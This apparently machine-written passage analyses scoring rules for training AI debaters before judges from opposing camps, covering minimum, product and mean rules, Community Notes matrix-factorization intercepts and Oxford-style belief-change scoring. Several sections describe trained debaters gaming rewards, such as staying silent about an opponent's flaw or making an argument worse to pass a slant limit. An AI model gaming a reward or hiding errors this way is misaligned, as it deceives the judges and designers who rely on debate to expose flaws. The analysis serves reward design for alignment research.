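The same paper looked at statements by the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts common ground for small groups of people who disagree. As the statements became more ambiguous, fewer participants strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed changed only modestly. If debates followed this pattern, an approve-or-reject verdict would miss part of the support lost through vagueness, because it counts slight and strong approval as the same. Asking judges how strongly they agree would show the shift from strong to slight approval.

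### When judges must choose between two debaters

So far, judges have rated each argument separately. In a forced choice, each judge must instead pick Alice or Bob. With two groups, the three rules then always give the same verdict. This follows from elementary algebra.

Let *L* and *R* be the fractions of Left and Right judges who pick Alice. Bob's shares are 1 − *L* and 1 − *R*. Alice's lead over Bob is her score minus his:

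- Under the mean, it is (*L* + *R*)/2 − (2 − *L* − *R*)/2 = *L* + *R* − 1.
- Under the minimum, Bob's lowest share is 1 minus Alice's highest, so her lead is min(*L*, *R*) − 1 + max(*L*, *R*) = *L* + *R* − 1.
- Under the product, it is *LR* − (1 − *L*)(1 − *R*) = *L* + *R* − 1.

If Alice's two shares add up to more than one, she wins by the same amount under all three rules. If the groups are the same size, the winner is the same as in a majority vote of the whole panel.

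The minimum and product therefore lose their extra protection against one-sided arguments. If we treat the running example's shares as forced choices, Alice wins by 0.10 with P, 0.02 with Q and 0.15 with R. P does better than Q even under the minimum rule, because Bob's support on the Left is only 0.10 when Alice uses P. If each group has 20 judges who vote independently, Alice would win about 81% of debates with P, 55% with Q and 85% with R, counting a tie as half a win.

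#### Three groups

With three groups, the rules can disagree again, as in these two invented debates.

| Fractions choosing Alice | Mean, Alice against Bob | Minimum, Alice against Bob | Product, Alice against Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.42 | 0.507 to 0.493, Alice wins | 0.42 to 0.45, Bob wins | 0.127 to 0.117, Alice wins |
| 0.96, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.487 to 0.513, Bob wins | 0.20 to 0.04, Alice wins | 0.058 to 0.022, Alice wins |

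In the first debate, Alice has a majority in two groups but loses under the minimum because her lowest group score is slightly below Bob's. A designer might want this kind of result from a minimum rule.

The second result is much stranger because Alice wins under both the minimum and the product, even though two of the three groups clearly prefer Bob, by 70% to 30% and by 80% to 20%. She wins because almost nobody in the first group picks Bob, so his lowest share is close to zero, while hers is 20%.

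A debater wins a forced choice under the minimum rule when their highest and lowest shares across the groups add up to more than one. The groups in between have no effect on the result. Alice can improve her chances by making her most loyal group even more loyal, since that lowers Bob's minimum. A designer who chose the minimum to encourage debaters to reach out to hostile groups would reward appeals to the friendliest group just as much.

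### Paying each debater its own score

One way to avoid this problem is to stop comparing the debaters and give each its own minimum, so its reward would depend only on its least favourable group. But this removes some of the conflict that debate relies on.

With two groups and a forced choice, the two rewards add up to

min(*L*, *R*) + min(1 − *L*, 1 − *R*) = 1 − |*L* − *R*|

The last term is the gap between the groups. When Alice uses P, she earns 0.20 and Bob earns 0.10. With R they earn 0.40 and 0.25, and with Q, 0.50 and 0.48. The smaller the gap, the more Alice and Bob have to share, so they have a common interest in narrowing it.

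Sometimes this common interest is harmless, for example if both debaters stop using slogans that only one group likes. But it can also give a debater a reason to keep quiet about an opponent's mistake. Suppose Alice and Bob each have the support of half the judges in each group, and Bob notices a flaw in Alice's proposal that matters mainly to the Left. If he pointed it out, he would gain another 20% of Left judges and lose 2% of Right judges. His shares would become 0.70 and 0.48, so his minimum would fall from 0.50 to 0.48. He therefore scores higher by saying nothing, even though mentioning the flaw would have won him the debate.

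This is a version of the problem in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, but here the cause is a score meant to encourage agreement.

Rewarding each debater with its own product would be less damaging in this case. Bob's reward would rise from 0.25 to 0.70 × 0.48, or about 0.34, so he would mention the flaw. But this isn't zero-sum either, because the two products add up to *LR* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *R*), the chance that a randomly chosen Left judge and a randomly chosen Right judge pick the same debater. Both debaters can still gain from making the groups agree. Only the mean avoids this problem, because the two debaters' means always add up to one.

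#### Restoring the conflict

The simplest fix is to reward only winning. The debater with the higher score gets 1 and the other gets 0, or each gets one half if they tie. One debater's gain is then always the other's loss, so Bob has a reason to point out the flaw. Giving each debater its own score minus its opponent's also works, and distinguishes narrow wins from large ones.

With two groups and a forced choice, though, both fixes make the mean, minimum and product equivalent again. A designer who wants opposed debaters but also a choice of rule that matters should have judges rate each debater separately. Suppose Alice's approval shares are 0.75 on the Left and 0.40 on the Right, while Bob's are 0.60 and 0.45. Alice wins on the mean by 0.575 to 0.525 and on the product by 0.30 to 0.27, but Bob wins on the minimum by 0.45 to 0.40.

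Even then, the minimum gives Bob less reason to look for flaws. Suppose he finds one that would reduce Alice's approval on the Left from 0.75 to 0.55 without affecting anything else. Her minimum would still be 0.40, so Bob would gain nothing by mentioning it. Her product would fall from 0.30 to 0.22 and her mean from 0.575 to 0.475, so he would benefit under either rule. This seems a good reason to prefer the product to the minimum in an adversarial debate. The product gives extra weight to the less favourable group while still rewarding criticism that matters to the other.

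Separate ratings become a forced choice again if committed partisans learn to automatically approve of their own side's debater and reject the other. A designer could check for this by counting how often judges approve of both debaters or neither.

### Equal approval as a different target

A designer might care about both how much the groups approve and whether they approve equally. Under maximum equal approval, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's test for AI answers, the best answer has the same approval rate on every side, and that rate is as high as possible.

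In this test, judges can approve without agreeing, as long as they think their side is represented fairly. The proposal is partly based on Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which aims for articles that people on all sides of a dispute accept as describing their positions fairly. Its moral argument is that people with different opinions deserve equal respect, even if their opinions aren't equally good.

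Rewarding equal approval usually leads to a similar choice to the minimum rule. In the running example, Q comes closest to equal approval, with a gap of only 0.02. If a writer can always trade some approval on one side for approval on the other, the minimum is highest where the two sides approve equally.

The two criteria differ when such a trade isn't possible. If one answer has 50% approval from each side and another has 70% from the Left and 55% from the Right, the second has more approval from both groups, so it wins under the minimum, the mean and the product. A strict requirement of equality would select the first. A debater rewarded for meeting that requirement could benefit from making its argument less appealing to the Left. The Center for Human-Compatible AI also describes its aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, and interpreting that as the minimum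 rule avoids the problem.

Another problem with penalising unequal approval in a forced choice is that both debaters lose the same amount, so the penalty doesn't affect who wins. If Alice's shares differ by 0.30 between the groups, so do Bob's. If each debater keeps its own penalised score, both benefit from a smaller gap, so they again have an incentive to cooperate.

It would probably be better to use the fairness question separately from the verdict. After a debate on immigration, a designer could ask each judge whether each debater had described the judge's view fairly. Someone arguing for a 20% increase in immigration can accurately explain why a restrictionist worries about rents and still disagree with her. The designer could require a minimum fairness rating from every group before a debater received any points for persuasion. This would penalize caricatures of the other side without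 requiring both groups to like the conclusion equally.

Such a requirement may be hard to meet on the most divisive questions. On whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the Center for Human-Compatible AI suggests that the best possible answer might win only 20% approval from each side, since people in bitter disputes often see even careful coverage as biased. That figure is a guess, not a survey result. The Center also suggests that evaluators may be able to consider only three to five groups in practice.

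### Why the reward model needs to know the groups

If a designer trains a reward model to predict the judges' verdicts, how the model learns can undo the choice of rule before the designer applies it.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard method, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns one score for each answer. In the ideal case, where people's preferences are fully known and the model can assign any scores, this method ranks answers the same way as the Borda count, a voting method. An answer scores highly if a randomly chosen judge is likely to prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

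This method already favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them, and critics of the Borda count have long argued that it can help bland options. But the method averages over everyone who provided comparisons, so the larger camp gets more weight, as it does under raw approval. The minimum and product rules need each group's approval share, which a single pooled score doesn't contain.

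The designer would therefore have to predict each group's approval separately, with either one model per group or a model that takes the group as an input, and then combine the predictions. Halpern and colleagues also discuss "Nash learning", which trains a system directly on pairwise preferences without first turning them into a single score. It is unrelated to the product rule because it doesn't multiply the approval of different groups.

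## What does a matrix-factorization intercept reward?

The minimum and the product both need a list of groups. Community Notes places raters along a line instead of in groups, so it scores each note by its intercept, one of the numbers its model fits to the table of ratings. Models of this kind, called matrix factorization, approximate a large table with a few numbers for each row and column. A debater's argument could be scored the same way. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) already uses the intercept to measure the helpfulness of text that language models help to write.

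### Approval at the middle of the line

The model predicts judge *u*'s verdict on argument *n* as μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ. If a judge is at the middle of the axis (fᵤ = 0) and neither lenient nor strict (iᵤ = 0), the prediction is μ + iₙ. The argument's intercept, iₙ, is therefore the approval the model predicts from such a judge, relative to the general baseline μ. The argument's factor, fₙ, is its slant, or how steeply predicted approval changes along the axis.

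In the running example, we fix the 80 Left judges at +1 and the 20 Right judges at −1, and set the baseline and everyone's leniency to zero. Argument R's approval share is 0.75 among Left judges and 0.40 among Right judges. Without penalties, the model fits a straight line through those two points, which gives R an intercept (the line's height at zero) of 0.575 and a slant (its slope) of 0.175. No judge on this panel sits at zero, so the intercept is a prediction for a hypothetical judge midway between the groups. It equals the equal-weight mean of the two approval shares because the number of judges in each group doesn't affect a line that passes through both points.

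The penalties pull the line away from those points. Let *x* be a judge's position and *r* her verdict, 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. Write *i* and *f* for the argument's intercept and slant. If the penalties apply once per rating, the fit minimises

average of (*r* − *i* − *fx*)² + 0.15*i*² + 0.03*f*²

At the lowest point of this expression, its derivatives with respect to *i* and *f* are both zero, which gives two equations:

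1.15*i* + 0.6*f* = A

0.6*i* + 1.03*f* = B

A is raw approval. B is the average of each verdict times the judge's position, or 0.8 times the Left approval share minus 0.2 times the Right one. The 0.6 is the panel's average position, 0.8 − 0.2. Solving the equations gives

*i* = (1.03A − 0.6B) / 0.8245

*f* = (1.15B − 0.6A) / 0.8245

For R, A is 0.68 and B is 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.52, so R's intercept is (0.7004 − 0.312) / 0.8245, or about 0.47.

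| Argument | Raw approval | Equal-weight mean | Intercept | Slant | Intercept with 20 Left and 80 Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Q | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| R | 0.68 | 0.575 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

As the last column shows, P's raw approval drops from 0.76 to 0.34 when the panel goes from 80% Left to 80% Right, but its intercept hardly changes. A designer who can't recruit a balanced panel can therefore use the intercept to get nearly the same scores from a lopsided one.

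The correction makes the intercept noisier. On the panel of 80 Left and 20 Right judges, one Right judge's verdict moves the intercept almost four times as far as one Left judge's, so the score depends heavily on the 20 Right judges. If judges vote independently, chance gives R's intercept a standard deviation of about 0.05, roughly three times its lead over P.

The penalties' effect depends on whether the formula applies them for every rating or only once. Wojcik and colleagues print them inside the sum over ratings, and the calculation above follows that reading. Andreou and Sirivianos, matching X's code, apply each note's penalty only once, so its effect shrinks as the note gets more ratings. With 100 verdicts, the intercepts would then be about 0.57 for R, 0.55 for P and 0.51 for Q, almost the same as the means.

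### Why an intercept needs a limit on slant

Both versions rank the arguments R, P, Q. That is the order under the equal-weight mean, whereas the minimum rule puts Q first and P last. People often describe Community Notes as requiring agreement from both sides, but nothing in the intercept itself requires it. Writing it in terms of the two approval shares makes this plain:

*i* = 0.417 × Left approval share + 0.395 × Right approval share

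Strong support at one end can make up for rejection at the other. If every Left judge but only 20% of Right judges approve of an argument, its intercept is 0.50, which puts it above R.

X adds a separate limit on slant for this reason, or at least with this effect. Truong and colleagues describe the basic rule as requiring a note to have an intercept above 0.4 and a slant between −0.5 and 0.5. Neither threshold suits the example. All three arguments pass the intercept test only because the baseline is set to zero. With a baseline of 0.2, R's intercept would be 0.31 and all three would fail. The slant limit would exclude almost nothing, because with judges at +1 and −1, even an argument that wins every Left judge and no Right judge has a slant of only 0.53.

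A designer has to choose a limit that suits the scale of her axis, and the choice can decide the winner. A limit of 0.30 rules out P, so R wins. A limit of 0.20 also rules out R, so Q wins.

Instead of imposing a cut-off, she could subtract a fraction of the slant from the intercept. With two groups at +1 and −1 and no penalties, subtracting the whole slant gives exactly the minimum rule's score (for R, 0.575 − 0.175 = 0.40). Subtracting less gives a score between the mean and the minimum, and Q scores higher than R once the fraction exceeds about 0.39.

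### Viewpoint gets the credit first

The heavier penalty on intercepts matters most when only one camp has rated an argument. Suppose 90% of Left judges approve of an argument and no Right judge has seen it. Since every rating comes from position +1, the data determine only the sum of the intercept and the slant, which should be close to 0.90. For a given sum, the total penalty is smallest when the slant is five times the intercept, which gives a slant of 0.73 and an intercept of 0.15. With equal penalties of 0.15, both would be 0.42, and the argument would clear X's threshold with approval from only one camp.

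Wojcik and colleagues chose the uneven penalties because they thought displaying a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one. The same caution is less useful if the designer assigns judges from both camps to every debate. It would still help when verdicts are missing, for instance because many of the Right judges drop out before the end.

### The Birdwatch survey test

Birdwatch originally displayed a note when at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". It later replaced that rule with one based on the note's intercept. In the 2022 paper, a note counted as helpful if its intercept was 0.40 or more and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or less. Notes in between needed more ratings.

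Wojcik and colleagues compared the two rules in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. Some respondents saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with a note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, which was no better than the average for notes picked by any of the tested algorithms. Notes chosen by matrix factorization made people 41% less likely to agree. A separate set of respondents rated how helpful the notes were. The matrix-factorization notes scored about 3 percentage points higher than the baselines among Democrats and about 10 points higher among Republicans.

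The researchers had used this same survey to choose the algorithm from several candidates, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is. In a second survey, of 15,935 people in April 2022, the estimated effect on agreement was 26%. That survey had no notes from the 84% rule for comparison and included notes that scored below the publication threshold, so the drop from 41% has more than one possible cause.

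For debates about values, the helpfulness ratings are more relevant than the effect on agreement, because measuring that effect assumes the tweet was misleading. The ratings suggest that the intercept selects text with wider appeal than a supermajority rule does. But nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, and an average can be high despite a split like that.

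*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares 8,805 notes from before and after the switch to scoring by the intercept on 28 February 2022. After the switch, the two camps became less distinct in the estimated positions of both contributors and notes. This also held for contributors active in both periods. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 0.32 to 0.39.

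It is unclear whether the notes got better. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.155). Average intercepts didn't change significantly either, but that is weak evidence against an improvement. Bertani and colleagues fitted each period separately, so a general improvement could have ended up in the baseline. The platform was also growing at the time, so they don't claim that the new rule caused any of these changes.

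### The rules X uses now

X publishes its scoring code and documentation in a public repository. The display threshold is still 0.4. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that a note scoring below −0.05 is "not helpful", a slightly stricter cutoff than the original −0.08, and that such a note can count against its author and the raters who liked it.

The full system has become much more complicated than one intercept and one limit. Andreou and Sirivianos list additional models for particular topics and groups of raters, a minimum number of net helpful ratings, and filters based on raters' tags. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated with data to June 2026) found that the original model, one extension of it and two variants determined the status of 89.4% of the notes in its sample. Only 9.4% of notes were rated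 helpful, while 87.1% still needed more ratings.

A pass-or-fail rule that leaves most cases undecided may suit a platform that prefers showing no note to showing a bad one. It would make a poor training reward because debaters would get the same "undecided" result after most debates, whether they narrowly missed the threshold or fell far short. Both debaters could also pass, and one well above the threshold would gain nothing by exposing the other's errors. Setting each debater's reward to its own intercept minus its opponent's avoids both problems.

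X also filters raters, which seems a bad idea for debates about values. In the 2022 version, the algorithm first gave each note a provisional label, then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, and ran again. Together with a similar filter on authors, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. Someone who keeps disagreeing with the consensus on factual corrections may well be careless or malicious, but someone who does so on immigration may just be in the minority. Removing that person's verdicts would make the panel look more united than it was.

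The filter isn't a dependable defence against sabotage either. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, it worked while saboteurs were rare, but once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the consensus enough to escape the filter.

### What a debater would learn to do

On the 80/20 panel, a one-point gain in Left approval adds 0.0042 to the intercept and a one-point gain in Right approval adds 0.0040. A debater trained on the intercept would pursue whichever gain was easier, which may well be more approval from the camp that already likes its side.

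The slant limit changes this only for an argument close to the limit. To meet it, the debater has to gain approval on the less friendly side or lose approval on the friendlier one, and losing it is usually easier. With a limit of 0.30, P fails because its slant is 0.40. If the debater makes the argument worse, so that Left approval falls from 0.90 to 0.72 while Right approval stays at 0.20, the slant drops just under 0.30 and the argument passes. Subtracting part of the slant is safer in this respect because, as long as the fraction is small enough, an extra point of approval from either camp always raises the score.

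Real panels also include moderates, whose influence on the intercept depends on how well both ends are represented. Suppose a panel has 75 judges at +1, 20 at zero and 5 at −1. If we ignore the penalties, the moderates' approval share makes up 52% of the intercept and each wing's makes up 24%. With so few judges at −1, the slope of the line is uncertain, so the intercept depends mostly on the moderates. On a panel of 40, 20 and 40, the moderates' weight falls to 20%, the same as their share of the judges.

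So a debater facing a lopsided panel would do best to win over the moderates, whom the model places at zero. A designer may want that, but the model can also place a judge at zero because she has given too few verdicts to show which way she leans, and the debater would then be learning to please newcomers.

### Scores that move, and losses that are hard to explain

So far, the judges' positions have been fixed. If the designer refits them, an argument's score can change without anyone changing a verdict. Suppose new data move the Right judges from −1 to −0.5. The middle is now nearer to the Right, so Right approval counts for more. R's intercept falls from 0.47 to 0.40, Q's from 0.41 to 0.38 and P's from 0.45 to 0.34, so P drops behind Q. If the Right judges moved to −0.3, Q would narrowly overtake R as well.

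The intercept therefore resembles the equal-weight mean only when the two camps are equally far from zero, which the model doesn't guarantee. Freezing the judges' positions during training would at least keep each camp's weight the same across debates.

Reproducing a score is possible but slow at X's scale. *Request a Note* (2025) reports a rerun of the algorithm that matched 99.7% of X's decisions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* ran only the first scoring phase, partly to keep the running time on the full dataset under 24 hours. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues could calculate final scores but not how each score changed over time, which would have taken several orders of magnitude more computing power than they had. A few hundred debate judges would produce a much smaller table, so computing time shouldn't be a serious obstacle.

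It would still be hard to tell why an argument lost, because P's intercept of 0.45 is also what an argument would get if 56% of each camp approved of it. P needs a better answer to the Right's objections, while the other argument needs to be more convincing to both camps. A designer can distinguish the two cases by recording the slant alongside the intercept, or by recording the predicted approval at each end of the axis.

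That doesn't help when the judges are divided over something the axis leaves out. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split raters along the left-right axis. They also measured a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. X had published 71.5% of the notes that barely split raters along this axis too, but only 11.7% of those that split raters most along it. A one-axis model rates a note in the latter group as slightly slanted and not very helpful, and doesn't show that raters at one end of the second axis liked it. Some of these notes may have been worse, since their intercepts stayed low when the researchers added the second axis. A debater in the same position would see a low score and almost no slant, and might reasonably conclude that its argument was dull even though half the judges had found it excellent.

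## Should a debater be paid for changing minds or for final agreement?

Final agreement is the share of judges who hold a position after the debate. A side that finishes with 80% may have argued well, or it may have started with 85% and lost support, and its final agreement is the same either way. Belief change subtracts the share who held the position beforehand, so a side that fell from 85% to 80% scores −0.05.

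Rewarding final agreement suits people who use a debate to make a decision, because they want to know what judges think after hearing both sides, regardless of how much the judges' views changed. It also requires asking each judge only one question. Rewarding belief change credits the debater only for what happened during the debate, but it is only as reliable as the judges' "before" answers.

The answer depends largely on who picks the sides. A debater that can choose its own position will choose a popular one if the designer rewards final agreement. Rewarding belief change makes an unpopular position more attractive, because it has more people to win over and fewer supporters to lose. Assigning the sides removes both incentives. Even then, final agreement can be a poor win-or-lose reward, because a side that starts with 90% support will nearly always finish ahead and neither debater will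 learn much from the result.

In the AI debates described earlier, an answer key showed whether a change of mind was an improvement. Without an answer key, a debater rewarded for changing minds earns as much for talking judges out of a sensible consensus as for talking them out of a prejudice.

### Oxford-style debates

Human debates have used belief change as a score for years. In an Oxford-style debate, the audience votes for, against or undecided on a motion before and after the speeches, and the side whose share of the vote rises more wins. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studied 108 of these debates from Intelligence Squared US, a public debate series. On the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the For side gained 20 percentage points and the Against side gained 5. Both sides could gain because undecided people had picked a side.

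The rule doesn't seem to favour either side of a motion. Zhang and colleagues counted 52 wins for the For side, 53 for the Against side and three ties. *Winning on the Merits* (2017), which covers much the same debates, counts 60 For wins in 118. Many results are close, with the two sides' gains differing by less than 10 points in 30% of the debates Zhang and colleagues studied.

In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, Drutman (2016) looked at 119 debates and counted only audience members who had taken a side. The winning side's share rose by 10.3 points on average. The median shift was 15.3 points on science and technology but only 7.6 on politics. Drutman suggests this is because audiences know less about science and have fewer party cues to follow. A designer who paid for raw belief change would pay about twice as much for a typical win on science as for one on politics, so they would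 need to compare debaters within a topic.

These are net figures, so they leave out people whose changes of mind cancelled out. The audiences also chose to attend, and probably enjoy hearing arguments more than most people do.

Some evidence suggests that debaters who answer their opponents get the larger swing. Zhang and colleagues tracked words that one side introduced during the open discussion and the other side then took up. Eventual winners took up more of their opponents' points than losers did, and in a small hand-checked sample they mostly did so to challenge them. A model based on such patterns picked the winner 63% to 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The correlation is modest, and general debating skill may explain both the winning and the greater engagement with opponents' points.

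### Why unpopular sides tend to gain

*Winning a Debate* compares several ways to choose a winner in 88 Intelligence Squared debates. If the side with more votes at the end wins, the winner is usually the side that started ahead. Under the official rule, which rewards changing minds, sides that start out very popular seem to be at a disadvantage. The For side began with at least 60% of the vote in seven debates and lost six of them.

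Seven debates are very few, but other counts show the same tendency. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Refuse To Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson reports that the initially less popular side almost always gained support in 27 earlier debates. He guesses that giving both sides equal speaking time makes them seem more equally plausible. Drutman found the same tendency in the larger set, and it was strongest in debates on science and technology. On politics and economics, popular positions were about as likely to gain support as unpopular ones, which is somewhat reassuring for debates about policy.

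In Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009), the economist Alex Tabarrok explains why the pattern is odd. If the teams are equally good on average, an audience that arrives split 30 to 70 should, on average, leave with the same split. New information can move people either way, but rational people shouldn't expect it to move them in a particular direction.

One of his two explanations is simple arithmetic. Suppose a fraction *c* of each camp changes sides, and one side starts with a share *s* of the audience. Its share then changes by

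*c*(1 − *s*) − *cs* = *c*(1 − 2*s*)

This is negative whenever *s* is above one half. If 10% of each camp switches and a side starts with 70% of the audience, it gains 3 percentage points and loses 7. Its opponent wins under the official rule, although both sides persuaded the same fraction of the people who disagreed with them.

A side can win on a small shift in votes, as in a debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat, where support for the motion fell from 67% to 64% (von Wendt, 2023, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*). Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organisers' own page, lists this as a win for the opponents, even though most voters still supported the motion. By the formula above, the same fall would occur if about 9% of each camp had switched. The fall may also not reflect any change of opinion, because the voting system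 failed and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email.

#### Counting the fraction converted

*Winning a Debate* tests a rule that removes the advantage of having more people to convert. A side wins if it converts both a larger fraction of the undecided and a larger fraction of its opponents than the other side does. If it does only one of these, nobody wins. This rule reversed the official result in six of the 88 debates.

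In a debate about whether safe spaces are dangerous, 57% of the audience began in favour, 25% against and 18% undecided. The For side won over 44% of those who began against and 39% of the undecided, while the Against side won over 26% of those who began in favour and 33% of the undecided. Because more people began in favour, Against's 26% was nearly 15% of the whole audience, while For's 44% was 11%. For finished one percentage point below its starting share and officially lost.

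Counting fractions has the reverse bias. Sides that started with at least half the vote nearly always won, because a few converts are a large fraction of a small opposing camp. So the choice between points and fractions partly determines whether popular or unpopular sides have the advantage.

#### Easy points

The economist Bryan Caplan won a debate under Oxford-style scoring, then criticised the method in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* (Bet On It). He notes that someone defending a position nobody initially holds can't lose. He also suspects that audiences reward appealing points that they understand at once but rarely hear. His example for an audience of young Democrats is the claim that immigration could hurt poor Americans.

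This is Caplan's impression, but the incentive is plausible. If the judges already know a strong argument, it has already affected their first vote, so repeating it changes little. When sides are assigned, paying for final agreement has the same problem, because an argument that changes nobody's mind doesn't raise final agreement either.

### Lying in the first vote

An audience member who wants Against to win can vote For before the debate and Against afterwards, so that she appears to have been converted although she never changed her mind. In an audience of 200, this lowers For's change by half a percentage point and raises Against's by the same amount, which moves the margin by a full point. Voting undecided before the debate would be less conspicuous but would move the margin by only half a point.

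Organisers know that audiences can game the vote. *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* describes a debate at the Soho Forum, a New York series Epstein directs, in which the negative side published a note proposing that people do this. That side won by 2.43 points. Epstein had no real evidence that the note had affected the outcome, but the Forum labelled the result "open to question". He believes that most people vote sincerely and that those who don't tend to cancel each other out. He still treats margins below 5 points as dead heats, which had occurred in 14 of the Forum's 60 debates.

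Tabarrok's other explanation for the underdog pattern, on Marginal Revolution, is that many people who say they are undecided are lying. He doubts that 30% of an audience really had no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex and then formed one that evening. Some of them may just have wanted to appear open-minded, but the baseline would still be wrong, and the vote would record a change that the debate didn't cause.

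As with group labels, paid judges have little reason to lie, and asking early helps. A designer could include the question in a questionnaire on many topics, days before telling the judges which debate they will hear.

### When one group has no room to move

Even if judges vote honestly before the debate, another problem appears when the designer combines belief changes across groups. Suppose 95% of friendly judges and 10% of hostile judges support a debater's side before the debate. The debater can use an outreach argument, which raises support to 97% among friendly judges and 40% among hostile ones, or a rallying argument, which raises it to 99% and 15%.

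The outreach argument wins over 30% of the hostile group. Under the minimum rule, it scores 0.40 on final agreement, against 0.15 for the rallying argument. On belief change, the rallying argument scores higher. The outreach argument changes friendly judges by 0.02 and hostile judges by 0.30, so it scores 0.02, while the rallying argument changes them by 0.04 and 0.05, so it scores 0.04. Friendly judges can't rise by more than 0.05, so they almost always determine the score, which researchers call a ceiling effect.

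A score meant to make the debater reach out to opposing judges would thus reward it for persuading the last few doubters among friendly ones. The score would also be easy to manipulate. If one of 20 friendly judges hides her support in the first vote, the group's measured change rises by 0.05, which is more than the difference between the two arguments.

The equal-weight mean doesn't have this problem. Average support before the debate is (0.95 + 0.10)/2 = 0.525 whichever argument the debater uses, so subtracting it from every argument's final average can't change how the arguments rank. It can change which debater wins, though. If the side finishes at 0.95 and 0.07, its average is 0.51, so it wins narrowly on final agreement but loses on change because it started at 0.525.

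Multiplying the two groups' changes in support gives the outreach argument the higher score, 0.006 compared with 0.002, but this method fails when support falls in both groups. An argument that loses 0.10 in each group scores +0.01, which is higher than either of those scores.

#### What a minimum of changes gets right

The minimum of changes does penalize a debater for losing existing supporters. Suppose the approval shares in the running example represent final agreement, and the side began with 0.60 of the Left and 0.15 of the Right. Argument Q finishes at 0.52 and 0.50, so it gains 0.35 on the Right but loses 0.08 on the Left. Its minimum change is −0.08, compared with 0.05 for P and 0.15 for R. The minimum of final shares ranks Q first because it doesn't count the supporters Q lost.

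A designer could keep this protection and avoid the ceiling problem by leaving a group out of the minimum if its support starts above, say, 0.90 and doesn't fall. The cut-off would be arbitrary, but the debater would no longer have to gain a few more points from people who already agree with it.

Subtracting one debater's score from the other's also removes the problem in a forced choice with two groups, because the minimum is then equivalent to the mean, as it is for final shares. Alice's lead is 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 with the outreach argument and 0.09 with the rallying one. The ceiling matters when there are more groups, when judges rate the debaters separately, or when each debater keeps its own score.

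### Putting changes on another scale

A designer can instead rescale the changes so that a small gain near the ceiling counts for more, for example by dividing each change by the largest possible gain. The friendly group can rise by only 0.05, so a gain of 0.02 scores 0.40.

Another option is to score debaters by the change in the log-odds of support. The odds are the share of judges who agree divided by the share who don't, so 0.95 support means odds of 19 to 1 and 0.99 means 99 to 1. Subtracting the logarithm of the odds before the debate from the logarithm after it gives the change, and any doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of movement.

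| Measure | Outreach argument: friendly, hostile | Rallying argument: friendly, hostile | Minimum prefers | Equal-weight mean prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement | 0.97, 0.40 | 0.99, 0.15 | Outreach | Outreach |
| Belief change | 0.02, 0.30 | 0.04, 0.05 | Rallying | Outreach |
| Share of room left | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.06 | Outreach | Rallying |
| Change in log-odds | 0.53, 1.79 | 1.65, 0.46 | Outreach | Outreach |

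Scoring gains as a share of the room left fixes the problem with taking the minimum across groups, but it distorts the mean. One more point among friendly judges is worth 18 times as much as a point among hostile ones, because the hostile group has 18 times as much room. The measure also penalizes losses oddly, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 among friendly judges scores −1. Nor is it zero-sum, because when Alice gains 0.02 among her friendly judges, she earns 0.40, while Bob loses only about 0.02 because he had 0.95 of room in that group.

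Log-odds do better here. In a forced choice, Alice's change in log-odds is always the negative of Bob's within each group, so averaging the groups keeps their rewards opposed. But taking the minimum across groups scores the outreach argument only slightly higher than the rallying argument, 0.53 to 0.46. If the rallying argument had reached 0.17 among hostile judges instead of 0.15, it would have scored higher, even though it would have moved only 7% of those judges and the outreach argument moved 30%.

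Log-odds are also awkward with small panels. In a group of 20 friendly judges, 0.95 means that only one disagrees. If she changes her mind, the odds become infinite. Adding half a vote to each count prevents this, but her change still counts as much as moving nearly four of 20 judges in the hostile group. All these figures are invented. Which scale fits real persuasion is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by topic.

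### A control group

Some opinions change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the debate, such as the news or being asked the question twice. A control group measures this. The designer randomly assigns some judges to skip the debate, asks them the same question, and subtracts their answers from those of the judges who heard it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a British policy position before and after a text conversation, using three scales from 0 to 100. After the first rating, the experimenters randomly assigned each person to a conversation with an AI or human persuader, or to a control conversation with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. A typical persuasive conversation took 14 minutes.

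The researchers then compared people's final ratings, adjusting for the issue and for each person's first rating, which made the comparison more precise. Everyone gave the first rating before the random assignment, so people who misstated their views should have been about equally common in every condition, which makes the comparison with the control group fair.

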